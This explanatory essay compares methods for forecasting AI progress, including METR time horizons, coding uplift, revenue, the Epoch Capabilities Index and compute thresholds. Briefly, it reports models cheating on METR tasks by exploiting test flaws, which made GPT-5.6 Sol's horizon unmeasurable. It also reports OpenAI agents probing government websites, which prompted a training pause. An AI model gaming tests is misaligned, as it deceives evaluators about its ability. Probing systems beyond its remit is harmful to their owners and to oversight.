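C is compute, S is software efficiency and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to success rates, and v sets how quickly automation follows from better AI. Software then improves according to

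dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour. People work only on tasks AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute.

Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the work, and that software efficiency was growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, so effective compute was growing 13x a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires the natural log of effective compute to rise by ln 99 / v, which is 3.0 to 8.4 OOMs. At the 2026 pace, that would take roughly three to seven and a half years. Simulations that include faster research and slower compute growth after 2029 give a median of 2032 for 99% automation (the note gives both the middle and the end of the year).

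In this model, 99% automation makes the effective labour on each remaining task 100 times larger, but it raises research output only about 1.6 to 5 times over Kwa's range for α. Kwa found that growth in compute had a larger effect on research output than growth in labour did.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the model a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and most of the simplifications make it more conservative. It has no accelerating time horizons and no separate research taste. AI's share of the work approaches 100% but never reaches it, and automated tasks can't substitute for the ones people still have to do. Without full automation or superhuman taste, the model can't represent how quickly superintelligence might follow. The model is less conservative in letting labour and compute replace each other more easily than the AI Futures Model does. Like the AI Futures Model,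 it ignores any boost to AI progress from growth in the wider economy.

METR takes the result as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The result shows that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't require accelerating horizons. But Kwa based his settings on educated guesses drawn from other timelines models and from asking around, so the agreement is only weak independent confirmation. The two models also forecast different milestones, automating 99% of all AI research and automating 100% of coding.

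Kwa's model drops time horizons, but he still has to make the hardest judgement, which is to guess v, the rate at which better AI turns into automated work. The result is most sensitive to v and β, although the dates move less than in the AI Futures Model. Slow automation alone pushes the median into 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6, near the top of his range, and a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. One commenter doubted that measurements of uplift would narrow the uncertainty as much as Kwa hoped, and thought the model gave far too high a probability of 99% automation before 2040.

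Kwa suggests estimating f and v from records of people using coding agents, repeated trials of how much AI speeds up work, and tests of older models on the jobs people now give to newer ones. He doubts anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did almost none of this work before 2025.

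## 2026: models outgrow the test tasks

Kwa doubted that time horizons were defined well enough for precise forecasts. During 2026, the best models also became able to do so many of METR's tasks that METR could no longer tell how long their horizons were.

### The top of the scale

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. That is twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress.

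As Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to bracket the model's ability. Few tasks were still too hard for Opus 4.6. Of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its February progress report.

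In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, so solving one more or one fewer changes the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR warns on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours. The suite has more tasks around that length, although METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve.

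The time horizon METR measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. Different ways of scoring these runs gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider these figures robust.

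### The March correction

In March 2026 METR corrected the curve-fitting error that had made its success curves too shallow. Regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values, had kept the steepness β too low.

The odds formula for METR's curve shows why this mattered most for strong models. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of tasks of length t, its 50% horizon is

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

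Suppose a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks. With β at 0.86, its horizon is 10.7 hours. With β at 0.75, its horizon is 12.4 hours, because a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. An error in β has less effect on estimates for weaker models, whose 50% point falls among tasks that METR has tested.

The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress at the recent pace, so the error was small compared with the uncertainty from having too few long tasks.

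### The cost of longer tasks

METR could extend the scale by adding longer tasks, but people have to build each one and then do it. A usable task also has to be a single piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. It wants tasks more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

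Human timings require many hours of skilled work. Suppose METR wants three successful timings for each of 20 tasks that take a 40-hour week, and half the attempts fail after taking just as long. It would need 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total in the original study. For tasks that take a month, it would need about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. If models' horizons double every four months, the hours needed to time a suite that keeps up with them grow eightfold each year.

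In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement of its new model, Daniel Kokotajlo already feared that METR would have "basically given up on measuring horizon lengths" by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing steadily or shooting up towards infinity, the question that most affects his own forecast. He also believed that METR's longer tasks tended to have more skilled human testers. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would on a consistent scale, because more skilled people finish sooner.

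Testing also takes time, usually at least one to two weeks per model, because METR runs each task six times, checks whether the model had a large enough budget and reviews possible cheating. In September 2026 METR's chart still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Forecasts that fell behind

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, the author of the biological anchors report, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had raised her median in case the faster recent trend was real.

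She withdrew the forecast within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February, about half her year-end figure. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but with ten months left she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every four months gives 68 hours by the end of the year and doubling every three months gives 121, so passing 100 hours would require growth near the fast end of recent estimates.

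Cotra, who now works at METR, also cited evidence from outside the test suite. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected from the agents' measured horizons. These jobs had unusually exact specifications, and she thought horizons on such work might already exceed 100 hours.

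The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters on questions that include 80% horizons. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. She still expected full automation to take longer, because AI seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out full automation in the near term. When horizon charts had a clear upper end, forecasters could say that some milestones were several doublings away, but the 2026 measurements were too imprecise for that.

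### Do month-long tasks exist?

Cotra suspected that the concept might break down at longer lengths. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. A small browser game that takes a day to write is also hard to divide, because the graphics, controls and rules keep affecting one another. A month-long software project is easier to divide, because one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system, and a written plan helps them fit the parts together.

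Very few tasks therefore take a year in the way that fixing a bug takes an hour. Cotra allowed that a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture might be an exception. If most large projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks at most, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some AI agents would divide up the work and others would do the parts.

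One of her colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it. Team time and solo time are similar up to about 20 hours, but beyond that solo time could quickly become much longer. Steady growth in team time would then appear as accelerating growth in solo time, which is what METR measures. This supports the AI Futures Project's expectation that doublings get easier, and gives a more concrete reason for it than the claim that planning skills carry over.

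It also makes that expectation less informative. Under METR's rule about mathematics problems, a month-long project that people can easily split up might not count as a month-long task. Cotra doubted that splitting would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months.

### What METR did next

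METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extended the scale with longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since at that rate a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. Forty-six hours is well above Cotra's January median but short of her revised guess.

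The new tasks partly answer Kokotajlo's worry because they show METR had not given up. But the update's open-ended tasks are hard to place on the same scale. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A longer horizon on tasks with checkable answers doesn't measure how far a model trails people on this kind of work.

METR has also tried measuring cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. This measure has the advantage of giving an AI partial credit for a small improvement and counting the cost of computing as well as labour.

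METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. Using interviews and figures from an AI model, METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of human work. The contest is close to actual AI research, but it is a single, narrow test, and METR calls the human cost very uncertain.

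### Coding uplift as an anchor

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. A horizon is hard to convert into uplift. According to METR, the conversion requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and coding by hand, and measuring this requires something like screen recordings.

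In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added uplift to its model anyway, along with revenue, because nobody could determine what time horizon an automated coder needs or how much the trend will accelerate.

The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If U is the present uplift, U* the uplift at which an automated coder arrives and T the doubling time, then

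wait = T × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x, which together give a wait of 21 months. The table replaces one estimate at a time with an alternative the project mentions, and counts the wait from August 2026.

| Assumption | Doublings | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
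| Requirement of 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds only four months. By comparison, Kokotajlo's one-year horizon requirement and Lifland's original 130 years are seven doublings apart. The project has a good case that uplift makes the target clearer. But the current value of uplift is now the main source of uncertainty, and the highest and lowest estimates of it give dates more than two and a half years apart.

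A METR study found an uplift from AI of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, though staff probably overestimate the benefit. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

The estimate of the doubling time has even weaker support. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

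The project argues that a steady bias in the surveys wouldn't affect the growth rate, but this is true only if staff exaggerate uplift *minus 1* by a constant factor. The first value is so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the number of doublings. If the true value was 1.1x, for example, there were 4.9 doublings. The surveys also covered different groups and summarized the answers differently. The earlier one used the median answer from heavy users of Claude Code, and the later one used a geometric mean.

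In the full AI Futures Model, three settings determine how much coding work AI can do at each level of effective compute. They are today's uplift, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of effective compute at which AI can do all of them. With the time-horizon anchor, the forecasters set that level directly by extrapolating the time-horizon trend. With the uplift anchor, they enter how fast uplift is growing today, and the model calculates the matching level.

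### Revenue as an anchor

Kokotajlo's December post included a simple revenue forecast. Leading AI companies had annualised revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. He gave this forecast some weight but trusted it less than the model.

In August the project linked revenue to AI ability instead of to the date. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the model, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, so the forecasters estimate the revenue when an automated coder arrives, convert it to an ECI score, and convert that score to effective compute.

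In the model, the ECI was 161 in August 2026 and rising by 15 points a year. Revenue had historically grown tenfold each year, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed 5x to 7x a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise in revenue would take 14 to 17 months, during which the ECI would rise by 18 to 21 points at its present pace.

Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters use their judgement to adjust for both. They give uplift the most weight because the value an automated coder needs is clearer for uplift than for either alternative.

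The project also switched its website's default measure from effective compute to the ECI. One reason was that any figure for effective compute already depends on a chosen measure of ability. It also doubted that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

### How much does the agreement show?

All three anchors gave similar dates for the automated coder, which struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they would produce. A fourth method, comparing the pace of events with the pace in *AI 2027*, gave a similar answer. The forecasters judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and at 75% an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo calculated that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

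The agreement is mildly reassuring about the target, but the same people chose the settings for every method, and all three anchors use the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is wrong, all three dates will be wrong. The project concedes that its members may have favoured values that fitted their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his results were overconfident, so he lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

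By November, evidence from inside the companies was changing forecasts more than the horizon chart was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on Anthropic's internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) describes many people, including the AI Futures Project, re-evaluating their forecasts in response. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who changed their forecasts were largely trusting METR's judgement.

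### Task length in the narratives of 2026

Task length remained the usual way to explain where AI was heading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, projected that if the trend held, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. That is a modest extrapolation, since a four-month doubling time turns 16 hours in spring 2026 into 80 hours, or two working weeks, about nine months later.

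A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the magazine Exame covered in September, said some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Reaching that date doesn't require the doubling time to shorten further. If the 50% reliability horizon starts at one working week in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches three months of work (500 hours) in late 2027. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it reaches the same length in mid-2028. The assumption that research projects behave like METR's tasks is harder to justify, because models still do worse on work that needs judgement.

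Some writers now infer horizons that METR hasn't measured. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points, which at 15 points a year means every four months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal index and concluded that the most powerful models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates assume that the old relationship between index scores and horizons still holds above METR's ceiling, so they can't show whether it has changed.

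OpenAI also sorts its own research work by task length. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. A rough calculation with METR's curve, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months.

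The same calculation puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The curve became shallower because success improved relatively more on the longer tasks. The 80% figures are approximate because they come from extending the curve well below the two ranges, but they help explain why Naam found slow progress in OpenAI's data while OpenAI reported large gains. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

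## What each measure captures and misses

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, just under 29 months later. Forecasters have measured the progress between them in several units, so this interval allows a direct comparison of the measures.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The horizons below come from METR (2026), the training compute and Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores from Epoch AI, and the effective compute from the AI Futures Model.

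| Quantity | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Increase | Doubling time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.5 OOMs | 17 months | Outside estimate |
| Effective compute | 1 | 10,000 | 4 OOMs | 2.2 months | Modelled |
| 50% horizon, new tasks | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 5.9 doublings | 4.9 months | Measured, with a fitted curve |
| 50% horizon, old tasks | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 4.7 doublings | 6.2 months | Measured, with a fitted curve |
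| ECI | 125.8 | 150 | 24.2 points | None | Calculated from benchmark scores |

The time horizon is the closest to a direct measurement, because METR ran both models on the same tasks. It is also the easiest to picture, as an increase from tasks that take a few minutes to tasks that take three and a half hours. But the choice of tasks alone changes the doubling time by more than a month.

Nobody has measured the four OOMs of effective compute. If the larger training run supplied half an OOM, better software must have supplied the other 3.5, or about 29x a year, which is nearly three times Anson Ho's central guess. Two rougher methods give smaller totals. Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms multiply to 10.7x a year, which implies 2.5 OOMs over the interval. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 32 times as much training compute as the smallest and scored 13.9 ECI points higher.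 At that rate, a gain of 24.2 points would take 2.6 OOMs.

The size of the total matters little while the old pace continues, because its effects cancel. If the interval covered 2.5 OOMs instead of 4, each doubling of the horizon took 0.42 OOMs instead of 0.68, but effective compute also grew more slowly. The effects no longer cancel when the supply of chips changes. Ten times as many chips would produce 2.4 doublings if the total was 2.5 OOMs, but 1.5 if it was 4, so an estimate of how much a chip shortage would slow progress depends on the total, which nobody can observe.

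### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI uses the same kind of curve as METR's time horizon. A model with ability C gets an expected score on a benchmark of

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. METR takes difficulty from human working time, while Epoch AI estimates it from the models' results. If many models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which one is harder. This links GPT-4 to GPT-5 even though tests that suited the older model are now too easy.

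The index therefore needs no human timings and can cover many more kinds of test, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a rise from 125.8 to 150 isn't a 19% improvement, and the ECI has no doubling time. Equal steps should in theory represent equal gains in ability, but a forecaster still has to find out how many points separate today's models from one that can do a given job.

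Both measures show the faster progress since 2024 within this interval. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Its ECI was 128.8, so the score rose 3 points in the first 14 months and 21 in the next 15. METR's comparison runs gave GPT-4o a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks. That is half a doubling in the first period and about 5.4 in the second, so the average doubling time of 4.9 months describes neither. Part of the later rise in the horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty barely increases. But the ECI also rose sharply in that period, so METR's tasks can't fully explain the speedup.

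When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule of thumb, the horizon should have doubled 4.8 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is almost exactly the increase measured on the old tasks, but more than one doubling below the increase measured on the new ones. Anyone who uses the rule to infer horizons above METR's ceiling therefore starts with an error of more than one doubling.

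Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for popular benchmarks, and that a specialised model can score low on the index despite being very good in its own field. The scores are less stable than their decimal places suggest. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 4 points lower than the March version, although both have the same estimated training compute.

### Horizons in other fields

A model has one figure for training compute, but its time horizon depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from published scores. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to fit a curve. In those cases it assumed that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the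 observed score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length in the benchmark.

| Field | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable (METR used another method) | About 20 months |
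| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The doubling times matter more than the gaps between horizons. A horizon 50 times shorter than another is 5.6 doublings behind. Making up that difference would take a little under two years at four months per doubling, but more than nine years at the pace of Tesla's software.

Even a large gap can have a simple cause. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a computer from screenshots, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the examined failures. Those models may have been able to plan the whole task. Inaccurate clicking is a weaker explanation for WebArena, where models had short horizons even though they could read a web page's underlying structure.

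A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong. A question about an hour-long film may take no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. In video tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR rejected as meaningless. METR also ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 3,000 questions and counted only the parts of each video that a viewer needed, but still found no clear relationship between length and success.

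METR found no field where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its selection was narrow. The benchmarks tested almost none of the skills required for management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. Nearly all of the evidence also came from tests that are easy to score, so METR couldn't tell whether AI performance on real work lags behind performance on these tests by a fixed factor or improves at a slower rate.

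### Cybersecurity and the token budget

The same model can have different horizons on the same tasks, depending on how much inference compute the tester allows. METR gives models enough compute for their performance to level off. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website.

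AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. It is unclear by how much, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

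The token limit makes trends easier to compare, but the resulting horizons are a poor guide to what an attacker with a large budget could do. In AISI's longer simulated attacks on company networks, performance was probably still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit. Since newer models gain most from extra tokens, the limit may also make the measured growth rate too low.

### Easily checked software

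The widest spread comes from within software engineering, the field METR's tasks were supposed to represent. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it puts them 2 to 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, these factors give:

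| Kind of software work | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Easy to check, few new ideas needed | 240 hours (six working weeks) |
| METR's suite | 12 hours |
| Typical internal task at an AI company | 4 to 6 hours |

At four months per doubling, the top and bottom rows are about two years apart. As of March 2026, Redwood Research's range for the top row was a month to several years.

This is because an agent can write its own tests and correct its program until it passes them, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. When an agent can't check its own work, a bad decision early on may go unnoticed until the end.

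Redwood Research tried this on two software projects that would have taken a person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was low quality. On a research task that depended more on good ideas, they made as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. These are one researcher's judgements about a handful of projects, with no timings of people doing the same work, and the factor of 20 is far less certain than METR's figures. The researcher had previously expected a factor of about 4.

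The gap for internal company tasks did not seem to be growing quickly, but the author also thought that AI judgement was improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to work as an agent. If so, a forecast for AI research should not use the doubling time for easily checked software tasks.

### Compute as a budget

Compute has the practical advantage that a developer chooses it in advance. The cost of a training run is

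cost = training compute / (operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the usual price, the run costs about $140 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in a month, and the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts.

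The same arithmetic shows limits to growth that an extrapolated chart of time horizons does not. A run of 10^29 FLOP, three OOMs larger, would cost $140 billion at these prices, more than OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2028. Finishing it in a month would require 100 million H100s, roughly what Dean expected the whole world to have at the end of 2027. Better chips would lower both figures, but a run of this size would still require building factories, power plants and data centres.

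A calendar trend also doesn't account for decisions to pause development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed government websites. At four months per doubling, a two-week halt would leave the horizon about 8% below the trend, which is far too little to detect. A six-month halt would leave it at just over a third of the trend value. Someone extending METR's line would have to subtract the lost months by hand. A forecaster whose model takes compute as an input can hold training compute flat during the pause and decide separately whether research on algorithms continues.

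### Compute in law

Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so lawmakers can base legal duties on that amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

A time horizon would make an awkward legal threshold. Nobody can measure it until the model exists, and a regulator would have to specify the tasks, the success rate, the token budget and the treatment of cheating. The treatment of cheating largely determined METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

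But the compute thresholds are a poor guide to ability. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has an ECI of 129, while Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot (January 2026), took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and has an ECI of 148. Only Llama, the weaker model, exceeds the European threshold. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models optimise harder for benchmarks, so the true gap may be smaller, but this effect is unlikely to explain all 19 points.

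A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took over 10^26 FLOP to train. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of the later models will be far from the frontier.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model is above or below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one table, with low precision, and at 3.8 × 10^26 in another. It estimated the compute of some models, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, from their benchmark scores, so those estimates can't serve as independent evidence of how compute affects ability. A regulator can demand the developer's own records, but most forecasters never see them.

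### The forecasts side by side

Each forecast needs a quantity that grows, a definition of the milestone and a way to turn growth into a date.

| Forecast | Input | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Effective compute | Compute requirement estimated from biology | When a developer can afford that much compute |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Effective compute | A second jump in ability like GPT-2 to GPT-4 | OOMs added per year |
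| Kwa and colleagues (2025) | Calendar time | One-month time horizon | Horizon doubling time |
| *AI 2027*, time horizon model (2025) | Months of progress at the 2024 pace, half from compute and half from algorithms | 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs | Horizon doubling time, adjusted for AI assistance and slower compute growth |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | A company's research compute | One-month time horizon | Projected compute growth, converted into horizon growth |
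| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Effective compute | 80% horizon that an automated coder needs, converted into effective compute | Compute growth and AI-assisted research |
| Kwa's simplified model (2026) | Effective compute | AI does 99% of AI research and development | Compute growth and AI-assisted research |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Effective compute | Coding uplift, revenue or time horizon, converted into effective compute | Compute growth and AI-assisted research |
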